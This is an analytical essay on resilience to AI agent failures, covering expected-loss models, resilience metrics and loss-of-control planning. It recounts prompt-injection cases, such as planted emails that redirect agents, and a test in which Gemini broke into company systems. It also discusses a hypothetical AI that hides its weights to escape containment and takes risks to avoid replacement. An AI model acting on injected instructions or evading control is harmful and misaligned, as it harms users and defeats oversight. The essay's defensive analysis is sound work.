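AI incidents can go months without a public announcement from the lab involved, as Google's case shows. In May, its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular told the affected AI labs about the fault in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for an announcement because Gemini had stopped itself each time and the safety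 checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did make sure the three victims knew. Until it confirmed the break-ins, Google had been one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

Near-misses are mostly absent from the public record of AI incidents. If an agent deletes a database and an employee restores it an hour later, nobody has much reason to publish anything. Successful recovery is therefore probably more common than the record suggests. Detection may also be slower than it suggests, since the record cannot include failures that nobody has found yet.

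Anthropic at least published how many runs it searched. In its July review, it found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. After finding the January case, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. But the break-ins happened in one company's hacking tests, with safeguards deliberately removed, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent that handles refunds would behave.

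## When does planning for failure add to prevention?

A company with a limited budget could spend all of it on preventing failures. The argument for spending some of it on what happens after a failure has three premises:

1. Some attacks on AI systems have no complete fix.
2. Nobody can foresee every way in which a system will fail.
3. The same preparations for recovery can work against many different causes.

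If these premises are true, some failures will happen however much the company spends on prevention, and preparation will reduce the harm from at least some of them. How to divide the money between prevention and preparation also depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much of it the company could reverse.

### Attacks without a complete fix

The usual example is prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's NCSC, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the database its commands and the visitor's text separately. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives a shop's instructions and a fraudster's email as one sequence of tokens,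 or pieces of text, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should instead reduce how often it works and how much damage it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one successful attack, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrains the agent against the attacks it finds. It expects this to lower the risk but gives no guarantee.

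Attacks have since become much harder. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By July, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

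Models released since then resist such attacks even better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of these attacks, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results make the first premise less pressing, but they don't refute it. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for attacks that work rather than choosing them at random. Opus 5 reached zero only with two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The second safeguard can work even after the model has followed hidden instructions, so part of the improvement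 may come from limiting what a compromised model can do.

The failure rate also depends on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol when attackers typed directly into the chat, but 3.77% when they hid instructions in content an agent was processing. The higher figure is more relevant to the refund agent, which reads strangers' emails all day.

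A low success rate per attempt can add up over a year. If each fraudulent email had a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others, 1,000 emails would give the fraudster a 63% chance of at least one payment. Real attempts are not independent, however. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would have had a 98% chance of at least one success by the 20th attempt, but the measured rate was still below 80% at the 200th. The yearly chance of compromise is therefore hard to calculate from a benchmark score, though it is probably well above the chance for a single email.

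### Failures that nobody foresaw

Risk analysts usually start by listing what could go wrong. They estimate how likely and serious each event is, then strengthen the parts of the system that need it most. In *Resilience*, Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent contrast this hardening with resilience analysis, which aims for a "soft landing" after something has gone wrong. They see the two as complementary, but warn that conventional risk analysts often dismiss severe events as too unlikely.

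The OECD paper *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* (Linkov, Trump and Hynes, 2019) calls resilience "threat agnostic" because an analyst can prepare for a disruption without having to identify the threat.

For example, in March 2026 a backdoor appeared in LiteLLM, software that many AI agents use to connect to language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before the bad version disappeared. A shop could easily have left this off its list of threats, or not known that its agent used LiteLLM. It would still have needed much the same things as after a fraudulent email, including a way to stop the agent, new passwords, a clean copy of the software and staff who could issue refunds.

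However, the third premise is only partly true. A clean backup helps after a bug, a fire or an attack, but if staff restore it without finding the cause, the same failure may happen again. Linkov, Trump and Hynes also warn that preparing for some shocks can make a system more brittle under others. For example, an agent that relied on short-lived passwords would stop working whenever the service that issues new ones went down.

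### A simple model of the loss

A simple formula shows when faster recovery is worth more than better prevention:

expected yearly loss = *p* × (*I* + *rT*)

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a compromise, *I* is the irreversible loss, *r* is the loss per hour of disruption and *T* is the number of hours to recovery. The figures below are invented and describe a retailer much larger than the shop, with *p* = 0.1, *r* = £50,000 and *T* = 100.

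| | Expected yearly loss if *I* = £1m | Expected yearly loss if *I* = £20m |
|---|---|---|
| No change | £600,000 | £2.5m |
| Halve *p* to 0.05 | £300,000 | £1.25m |
| Cut *T* to 20 hours | £200,000 | £2.1m |
| Do both | £100,000 | £1.05m |

With these figures, faster recovery and prevention save the same amount when the irreversible loss, *I*, is £3m. If *I* is £1m, most of the damage comes from the long disruption, so faster recovery saves more. Prevention saves more if *I* is £20m, because most of the damage is then permanent.

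The retailer can choose between the two measures without knowing *p*, the chance of a compromise. Whether a compromise is likely once in ten years or once in a hundred, halving its chance halves the expected loss, and cutting *T* from 100 hours to 20 reduces the expected loss by the same proportion as before. The retailer does need an estimate of *p* to decide whether either measure is worth its price.

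The retailer also needs to know whether a prevention measure would halve *p*, which may be hard to establish. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated. The retailer can check its recovery time more directly by timing a practice restoration.

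Better prevention lowers the value of faster recovery. Cutting *T* to 20 hours saves £400,000 a year when *p* is 0.1, £200,000 when *p* is 0.05 and only £40,000 when *p* is 0.01. Faster recovery also lowers the value of better prevention. Halving *p* saves £300,000 a year when recovery takes 100 hours and £100,000 when it takes 20. The two are therefore partly substitutes in the economic sense, although planning for failure complements prevention in the everyday sense, because it deals with what prevention misses.

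Among other simplifications, the model treats *I* as fixed, but an attacker who stays in the system for a month can usually steal more than one who stays for an hour. Earlier detection can therefore reduce the permanent loss as well as the disruption.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Recovery cannot undo some kinds of harm. Once a thief has copied customers' addresses or a model's weights, the company has no reliable way to get every copy back. Nobody can reverse a death, and people who lost control of an AI system might never regain it. In these cases, it is right to put most of the effort into prevention.

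Planning for failure can still make the permanent loss smaller. Suppose the retailer with £20m at stake divides its customer records so that a hijacked agent can reach only a tenth of them, and *I* falls to £2m. The expected loss drops from £2.5m to £700,000, a larger reduction than halving *p* would achieve, even though recovery still takes 100 hours.

Developers have some rules of thumb for doing this. Simon Willison, a software developer, warns of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, read content from strangers and send messages out. A single injected prompt can then make the agent steal the data. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent only two of these three abilities unless a person approves its actions. The refund agent has all three. David C recommends that a model reading somebody's message have no more powers than that person. The refund agent could then look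 up the sender's orders but nobody else's.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, says the trifecta and the Rule of Two are useful for limiting the damage from an attack but are not complete defences. Researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three abilities.

An average also hides how large a rare loss can be. The retailer with an expected loss of £2.5m a year would lose nothing in most years and £25m in a bad one, which might bankrupt it. Deaths fit the formula even less well, because someone would have to put a price on them and could then offset them against quicker refunds. A company would do better to set a limit on the chance of such harm first, and use the formula only for systems that meet it. If a system can't meet the limit, the company can follow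 David C's advice and do the job without a language model.

### Could a recovery plan excuse weak prevention?

People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Similarly, a manager with a good recovery plan might put off a security fix, reasoning that the team can always restore the system.

Sometimes that would be the right decision. If recovery takes 20 hours and the permanent loss is £1m, halving *p* saves £100,000 a year, so the retailer has little reason to spend £200,000 on it.

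The danger is greater when other people bear the loss. Suppose that a compromise would cause £20m of permanent harm, with £1m falling on the retailer and the rest on customers whose details the thief sells. A manager who counts only the retailer's own losses would use the left-hand column of the table and choose faster recovery, whereas one who counts everyone's losses would use the right-hand column and choose prevention. The retailer could recover within a day and regard the incident as well handled, while its customers dealt with identity fraud for years.

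Recovery plans are still needed, since customers also suffer when a service stays down. A better solution than abandoning them is to count the losses of everyone affected and require basic precautions that no recovery plan can replace. A regulator or a large customer may have to insist on both measures, because the retailer gains little from protecting people whose losses it does not pay for.

### Safeguards that add weaknesses

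Kott and Linkov (2021) warn in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* that every added mechanism may give attackers a new target or interfere with mechanisms already in place. An automatic response may also set off further failures and disable the system it was meant to protect. A second copy of the order database helps the shop recover, but attackers could steal addresses from that copy too. A switch that turns off the agent helps staff, but it also helps anyone who wants to stop the shop from trading.

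A flaw in the coding tool Cursor shows how this can happen. Some coding agents have an allowlist of commands they may run without asking for permission. Help Net Security describes how the flaw let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that a harmless command on the list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because the command was already approved.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much extra risk a recovery tool can add before it does more harm than good. Suppose the tool cuts recovery from 100 hours to 20 but also gives attackers a new way in. If the permanent loss is £1m, the yearly chance of compromise would have to rise from 10% to 30% to cancel the benefit. If the permanent loss is £20m, a rise to about 12% would be enough. Companies that hold very sensitive data therefore need to be more careful about what they add to their systems, even to improve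 resilience.

Kott and Linkov propose comparing how a system recovers with and without a given set of controls. They do not claim to have a finished method, and they consider the measurement of cyber resilience to be in its infancy. Until better methods exist, simple mechanisms with few powers are a sensible choice. For example, a program that can only freeze payments is much less useful to an attacker than one that can also change passwords and rewrite the agent's instructions.

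### Dividing a limited budget

Each further improvement in prevention tends to bring a smaller benefit. In the £1m case, halving *p* saves £300,000 a year the first time, £150,000 the second and £75,000 the third, and nothing in the model implies that later halvings cost less. Li and Zhu (2025) argue in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* that absolute security is neither achievable nor economically sustainable. Linkov, Trump and Hynes argue that hardening a system against every unlikely disaster would cost too much.

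Resilience costs money too, much of it spent on things that may go unused for years, such as trained staff and spare equipment. Suppose that halving *p* costs £150,000 a year, and that cutting *T* to 20 hours costs the same. The table below adds this spending to the expected loss.

| | Total yearly cost if *I* = £1m | Total yearly cost if *I* = £20m |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £600,000 | £2.5m |
| Prevention only | £450,000 | £1.4m |
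| Faster recovery only | £350,000 | £2.25m |
| Both | £400,000 | £1.35m |

When the permanent loss is £1m, the retailer does best to buy faster recovery alone. If it had bought prevention first, faster recovery would still have been worth adding, and the retailer would have paid for both, which costs £50,000 a year more than faster recovery alone. Comparing whole combinations is therefore better than approving projects one at a time.

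When the permanent loss is £20m, prevention is the first priority. Faster recovery is still worth adding, because it saves a further £200,000 a year for £150,000. Planning for failure can therefore add to prevention even when most of the harm is irreversible, if the remaining disruption costs more than the preparations.

### Planning for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) extends the argument to catastrophes. It uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition is much narrower than the US agencies' "control incident", which could involve a single agent that somebody soon switches off.

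If regaining control of an AI is extremely costly but possible, Gruetzemacher proposes two steps. The first is containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The second is threat neutralisation, which means removing the danger before anyone restores those resources. For example, an AI might hide parts of its weights on people's home devices, along with a program that reassembles them once the news reports that restrictions are ending. Reconnecting the networks too early would then allow the AI to run again.

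The right containment depends on whether the AI is working against people. In an accidental loss of control, automated systems might react to one another too fast for anyone to step in. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift.

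The measures range from isolating a system within one data centre to shutting down electricity across whole regions. Because the largest shutdowns could harm billions of people, Gruetzemacher would use a measure only when the damage from the incident is at least comparable to that from the measure.

A response plan is useless if control is impossible to regain. For such cases, Gruetzemacher argues for work in advance that would make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible. Robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorisation from systems under human control, and power stations could have physical off switches that no software can bypass. Much of this is prevention, but it is designed for the possibility that an AI escapes control, and is meant to keep that escape reversible.

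The paper also recommends preparing society for the shutdowns themselves, for instance with food supplies, medicines and backup power. Leaders who expect people to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. This may be the most persuasive part of the argument, and it also applies to small systems. The shop's manager will switch off a suspect agent sooner if three clerks are ready to take over refunds.

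Gruetzemacher suggests that such preparations could also deter an AI from trying to take control by making success look less likely. This assumes that the AI weighs its chances, knows about the preparations and believes that leaders would use them. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

The framework depends on other strong assumptions as well. It does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control. Gruetzemacher says the response should still work if detection and verification are poor, but also wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, and these positions are hard to reconcile. Moderate containment measures work only if the AI relies on equipment the authorities can reach, which may not be true if it has spread to consumer devices. The off switches and authorisation codes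 work only if even a superintelligent AI cannot get around certain physical and mathematical limits, and if engineers have built the equipment without leaving another way in.

Politics is a further difficulty. Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, and circuit breakers may well be, since stock markets and power grids already use them. But Gruetzemacher also concedes that preparing for escalation would take a lot of political capital, that it is unclear which organisation could manage the larger programme, and that no country could contain a widely distributed AI without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

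## How can behaviour after a failure be measured?

Analysts often reduce the curve of function over time to a single score so that they can compare two systems, or the same system before and after a repair. Kott and Linkov discuss a score based on the area under the curve.

### A score from the curve

Let *F(t)* be the system's level of function at time *t*, and let *Tm* be the length of the mission, meaning the period over which the system has a job to do. For the shop, *F(t)* could be the number of refund requests it answers correctly per hour. The area under the curve is then the total number of correct answers. Dividing that area by *Tm* gives the average level of function, and dividing the average by *F(0)*, the level at the start, turns it into a share of normal:

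*R* = (area under *F(t)*) / (*F(0)* × *Tm*)

Suppose the shop normally answers 100 requests an hour and a failure cuts this to 50 for six hours of a 24-hour day. It answers 2,100 requests instead of 2,400, so *R* is 0.875. A score of 1 means the shop lost no function, and 0 means it lost all function for the whole day.

*F(0)* is a fair reference point only if normal function is steady. If a shop gets few emails at three in the morning, a measurement started then would overstate its resilience because *F(0)* would be low. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a version of the method that avoids this problem by dividing the area under the measured curve by the area under a baseline curve, recorded on a mission without an attack. The shop could use the same weekday a week earlier as its baseline.

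*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) tests the area method on a simulated military vehicle. Imitation malware stopped the engine's cooling fan from switching off, which wasted fuel, and the vehicle's defences responded by reinstalling the fan controller's software. In an 800-second run, an attack that began at 283 seconds reduced the area under the fuel efficiency curve by 10.76% compared with a run without an attack, and one that began at 619 seconds reduced it by 11.42%. Both figures cover only the part of the run in which the vehicle was performing worse than normal.

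### Four criteria for a good measure

Epidemiologists have a list of considerations, the Bradford Hill criteria, for judging whether one thing causes another. Kott and Linkov take it as a model and suggest four criteria for measures of resilience:

- **Repeatability:** measuring the same system again with the same tools gives roughly the same value.
- **Consistency across missions:** similar missions give similar values.
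- **Monotonicity in defences:** much stronger defences give a higher value.
- **Monotonicity in attacks:** much stronger attacks give a lower value.

A measure can break one of these rules and still be sound. If the shop adds a second model to check refunds and *R* falls, the measure may be faulty, or the checker may be delaying honest customers. Kott and Linkov would first look for an explanation like the delay, and question the method if they found none.

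The two vehicle results are close together, which is encouraging for repeatability, but they come from one vehicle and one imitation attack. Repeatability is harder to achieve with language models because, as Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*, identical inputs to an AI system may not produce identical outputs. A fraudulent email that fools the refund agent once might fail the next time, so the shop would need to repeat a test many times and report the range of scores.

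An assessment would also need to cover more than one kind of failure. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) argues that a single performance curve shows how a system handled one event, and that several curves give a better picture of its general ability to cope. If a shop's system scores well after a fraudulent email, that is little evidence of how the shop would manage if its model supplier went offline.

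### Different failures with the same score

Two hypothetical systems both start a ten-hour period at 100%. System A falls to 20% at hour 2, stays there until hour 4 and then recovers fully. System B falls to 80% at hour 2 and stays there to the end.

For A, the area is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.2 + 6 × 1 = 8.4. For B, it is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4. Both score 0.84, although A nearly stopped and then recovered, while B declined less but did not recover.

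The tie also depends on when the analyst stops the clock. The table assumes that B remains at 80%.

| Length of the mission | *R* for system A | *R* for system B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10 hours | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100 hours | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Unlike a vehicle's journey, a refund service has no natural end, so somebody could make B look better by setting *Tm* to five hours, or A by setting it to 100. The shop should therefore choose *Tm* before it starts measuring.

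Even with *Tm* fixed, the right choice between A and B depends on the service. Two hours at 20% could be deadly for patients who are monitored by the system, while an online shop would probably prefer that to permanently losing a fifth of its capacity. Anyone reporting *R* should therefore also report the lowest level, the recovery time and the final level. For A these are 20%, two hours and 100%. For B they are 80%, no recovery within ten hours, and 80%.

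Engineers in other fields already report several measures of how a system behaves after a failure. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which covers metro disruptions, groups the usual measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate. Rate matters because a slow decline gives staff time to step in, while a sudden one may not, even if both reach the same lowest point.

All these numbers depend on where the analyst marks the start and end of each stage. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, warn that results vary between analysts when people mark the stages by hand. They instead trained machine-learning models to mark the stages, using simulated failures in wireless networks, then applied the models to a simulated airport in bad weather. The best models' estimates of overall resilience were off by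 less than 1% for the networks and by 1.65% to 9.56% for the airport. These are good results, but each simulated disruption had a definite start, whereas an AI model that gets slightly worse every week has no obvious moment at which the failure began.

Recovery needs a definition too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which tracks how people perform when AI help becomes unreliable, dates recovery from the first sustained return to a preset share of starting performance (90% in its chess analysis). Requiring a sustained return matters for the refund agent, which might work correctly for an hour after a restart and then read the planted note in its memory again.

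### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A system may get a high resilience score only because the attack was weak. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) gives the example of a system that recovers completely from one attack, then scores lower after a longer or more intense one, although the system has not changed. The agents in the paper are mainly programs that defend other systems rather than language-model agents, but the problem applies to both.

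They propose replacing time on the horizontal axis with the attacker's cumulative effort. Analysts could then compare how much function two systems keep after the same amount of effort. In the shop's case, effort might be the number of different fraudulent emails or the hours a skilled tester spends writing them.

If nobody attacks, the effort is zero and so is the area, even though the system is working perfectly. Ligo and colleagues suggest treating resilience as undefined when there is no attacker. That may suit a military vehicle, but the shop would have no score for a software bug or a power cut, so it would also need the ordinary time-based curve.

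Another option is to estimate the strength of the attack and the defence separately. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models* calls area measures "rather simple" because they reveal little about the processes behind a curve. Ellis and colleagues fit a model with two phases. While the malware acts unopposed, function (*F*) falls at the rate *M* × *F*, where *M* describes the attack's impact. Once the defences start working, function rises at the rate *B* × (*N* − *F*), where *B* describes the defence's impact and *N* is the normal level of function.

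For example, if *M* is 0.1 per hour and the shop takes five hours to respond, function falls to about 61% of normal. If *B* is 0.5 per hour, the remaining gap then halves roughly every 1.4 hours. A stronger attack raises *M*, better recovery tools raise *B*, and faster detection shortens the decline, so the shop can tell which of the three has changed. But the model assumes a smooth decline followed by a smooth recovery, so it suits an engine wasting fuel much better than the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

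Ligo and colleagues also find it hard to say what *F* should be. Engineers can easily measure the speed of transactions or the number of users served, but these may have little to do with what the system is for. In one military simulation they describe, an attack halved the systems' performance without much affecting the mission. Similarly, if the shop sends out all its refunds at five o'clock, a payment tool that breaks at nine and works again by noon doesn't delay any of them. Ligo and colleagues would rather measure how much of the mission the system accomplishes, though they concede that indirect dependencies make this harder.

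### When the system stays up but its answers get worse

The choice of *F* matters especially when a system degrades silently. Shelby describes a bank that keeps using its credit-scoring model as it moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every availability measure stays normal, but its decisions fit the new customers less and less well. Shelby compares this with grey failure, a term from distributed computing for a component that is neither fully working nor fully broken.

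Suppose the model judges 90% of applicants correctly at first, and the share falls steadily to 72% over ten weeks. *R* is 1 if *F* is uptime, but 0.9 if *F* is the share of correct decisions, which averages 81%. The final level, 72%, is more alarming than either score because the model is still getting worse.

Correctness is much harder to observe than uptime. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to rely partly on indirect signs. Shelby recommends checking whether new applicants differ from earlier ones, whether predicted risks still match outcomes, and whether the model still answers test cases correctly. The bank should also decide in advance how much error counts as failure, as part of its impact tolerance. Shelby acknowledges that such monitoring is considerably harder when an outside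 supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

The shop has an easier job, because a clerk can recheck a refund in a few minutes. If 5% of refunds are wrong and a clerk checks one at random every hour, the clerk has a 46% chance of finding a wrong one within 12 hours. With five checks an hour, the chance rises to about 95%. These figures assume that the clerk recognises a bad refund, which a clever fraudster would try to prevent. Still, they show how a shop can detect bad refunds sooner by using a known amount of staff time.

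### A separate curve for harm

A compromised agent can also cause harm while doing all its normal work correctly. Suppose that each hour the refund agent handles 95 honest requests and, on a fraudster's instructions, issues five fraudulent refunds of £200 each. After 12 hours, the shop has lost £12,000 through 60 fraudulent refunds. Every honest customer got the right answer on time, so *R* is still 1. If the shop reverses 45 of the fraudulent refunds, it recovers £9,000 and £3,000 remains lost.

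A second shop notices the same fraud after three hours and switches its agent off. Clerks then keep the service at 40% for the other nine hours. The shop's *R* is (3 + 9 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.55, and it has lost £3,000 before reversing anything. Judged by *R* alone, the shop that noticed nothing for 12 hours did far better. A manager whose bonus depended on *R* would have a reason to leave a suspect agent running.

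Redefining function as the share of all refunds that are correct would not fix the score. The first shop would then score 0.95, but a shop that lost no money to fraud and made one honest customer in twenty wait an extra day could get the same score. The first shop's score would also be the same if each fraudulent refund were £2,000 instead of £200.

A simpler method is to draw a second curve showing the total harm not yet undone. For the first shop, this curve climbs by £1,000 an hour to £12,000, falls as the bank reverses payments, and levels off at £3,000. The peak is useful as well as the final level, because the shop must do without the full £12,000 while it waits for the bank.

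The shop can also use the curve to compare detection with reversal. Catching the fraud after three hours and recovering nothing would leave the same £3,000 loss as catching it after 12 hours and reversing three-quarters of the payments. If the fraudster had copied customers' addresses, the curve would rise and not come back down.

Money, exposed records and injuries need separate harm curves, so that a large recovery of money cannot hide an injury.

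### A short list of measures

The two curves provide most of what the shop needs. The table adds measures of how far the failure spread and how well the shop cleaned up. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which the first shop noticed the fraud after 11½ hours, froze payments half an hour later, and had clerks answer emails while staff checked the agent.

| Measure | What to count | Unit | Refund agent |
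|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person or monitor notices | Hours | 11.5 |
| Time to contain | From detection until the harm stops spreading | Minutes or hours | 30 minutes |
| Blast radius | Systems, records and people that the failure could reach | Number of each | One payment tool, one mailbox and all customers' order records |
| Lowest function | Lowest level of correct service, compared with normal | % | 40% |
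| Time to a trusted state | From detection until staff have checked every component against a sound version | Hours or days | 3 days |
| Share of actions reversed | Harmful actions undone, divided by all harmful actions | % | 75% |
| Residual harm | Harm left after all reversals | Pounds, records or injuries | £3,000 |

Investigators can calculate the time to detect only once they know when the failure began, and they may have to revise the figure if they find an earlier fraudulent payment. Alongside the blast radius, the shop should list what the agent actually reached, in this case 60 payments. If fraudulent refunds differ in size, the shop should calculate the share reversed by value as well as by number, since it might recover 45 small payments and lose 15 large ones.

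The time to a trusted state can be longer than the time to normal service, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent may be answering 95% of emails correctly on Friday while a planted instruction is still in its memory. Restoring a trusted state can also destroy legitimate work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), which tests attacks on the stored state of agents that people run themselves, finds that the amount lost in a rollback depends on how people use the agent. The average number of stored items changed per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 across workloads. A shop that rolls its agent back should therefore record what it lost as well as what it repaired.

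None of these numbers fully describes how well somebody handled a recovery. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare plans for repairing damage done by AI agents that operate computers. From an initial study with 20 programmers, they identified eight qualities that people care about in these plans. Besides speed and thoroughness, these include whether the plan causes new harm, how well it keeps people informed and whether it respects users' choices.

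Li and colleagues then collected judgements on 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single mark for "quality of recovery" would therefore depend heavily on who gave it. Measurements in hours and pounds are easier to agree on, and they also guard against the bias towards quick fixes.

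### A catalogue of nearly 500 metrics

Large organisations may want more than seven measures. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a catalogue of nearly 500, which Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2018) describe in *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring*. They group the metrics by eight objectives, three of which deal mainly with what happens after something goes wrong.

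| Objective | Example from the catalogue | Version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Time from the disruption until essential functions reach a minimum acceptable level | Hours until urgent refunds resume |
| Constrain | Number of resources compromised outside an area after defenders isolate it | Customer accounts the fraudster reaches after the shop cuts the agent off |
| Reconstitute | Share of restored applications whose behaviour staff have checked | Share of the agent's tools that staff test before restarting it |

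Bodeau and colleagues call performance metrics "necessary but not sufficient", because a hidden attacker may never disrupt the service. They therefore include checks of correctness under "Continue", such as the share of critical data that staff have verified since the response began. The catalogue predates today's AI agents, but these checks apply well to a compromised agent.

Many of the metrics describe preparations, such as the share of systems with a backup or the time since the last exercise. Others describe results, such as how long it took to rebuild a database. Preparations are easier to count because nobody has to wait for a failure or stage one, but they are weaker evidence. For example, PocketOS had backups of its live database in April, but the agent deleted them together with the original.

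Bodeau and colleagues don't expect any organisation to use all 500 metrics, because collecting data costs money. They want each organisation to pick the metrics that are relevant to its decisions, adapt them, and write down exactly how to calculate them so that others get the same answer. They are wary of combining the results into one number, because such a number either depends on one assumed situation or tries to cover so many that nobody can calculate it. They would treat a complicated formula as "a starting point for discussion" between people with different priorities.

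Bodeau and colleagues offer their own scoring method, which they demonstrate with a hypothetical example. The people responsible for a system rank its objectives, and experts judge how well the system meets each one under a stated threat. A manager can use the total score to compare possible improvements to one system, and can trace any change in the score to particular activities. The method is a sensible way to organise expert judgement, but a high score is not evidence that a system will recover quickly.

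### From failure paths to residual risk

A manager may also want to estimate, before anything goes wrong, how much risk will remain once controls are in place. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods for AI agents and robots. CPSAINT describes how a failure moves through a system, and FRIESA-K turns that description into a risk score.

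CPSAINT divides a system into seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, compute, actuators, environment and time. Each layer can fail in five ways: corruption, delay, omission, replay and abuse of its coupling to other parts. An analyst writes a failure path as an ordered list of layers, with the way each one fails. For the refund agent, a path might start with corrupted data (the fraudster's email), continue with corrupted compute (the agent accepts the false approval), and end at the actuator (the payment tool sends money to the wrong person).

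FRIESA-K then gives the path a score:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / *K*

Frequency is how often the threat arises, reachability is how exposed the path is, and exploitability is how feasible the attack is. Severity covers only the final outcome, and amplification covers how far the damage widens on the way there, so that analysts do not count the same harm twice. *K* is the effectiveness of the controls:

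*K* = (chance of catastrophe with baseline controls) / (chance of catastrophe with the controls under study)

If a spending cap and a separate guard cut the chance of a catastrophic loss within a day from 40% to 10%, *K* is 4 and the risk falls to a quarter of its original level.

Karim and colleagues calculate these chances with a Markov model. The system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and recovered, and each possible move has its own rate. Catastrophe is an absorbing state, which the system cannot leave. This improves on asking an expert to rate a control as "strong" or "weak", because the shop could estimate the rates from how long it took to detect and contain past failures.

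They also add a penalty for the expected time a system spends in a degraded state that nobody can properly observe, so silent degradation affects the score even when it never leads to a catastrophe.

The method's two examples are a warehouse robot that may stop too late because of a corrupted sensor reading, and a bank's loan-document agent that may receive a corrupted record or prompt. Both calculations cover three-quarters of a second. The third row of the table below is derived from the first two.

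| | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with the controls | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| *K* | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Chance of catastrophe at baseline | 77% | 30% |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

A 22% chance of catastrophe every three-quarters of a second is unrealistic for a bank. Karim and colleagues used default values for the inputs, and they say that the scores are only for comparison and do not correspond to money or physical damage. The comparison also depends heavily on those inputs. Severity multiplied by amplification is 2.64 times as high for the robot as for the bank agent, and the robot's final score is 2.65 times as high.

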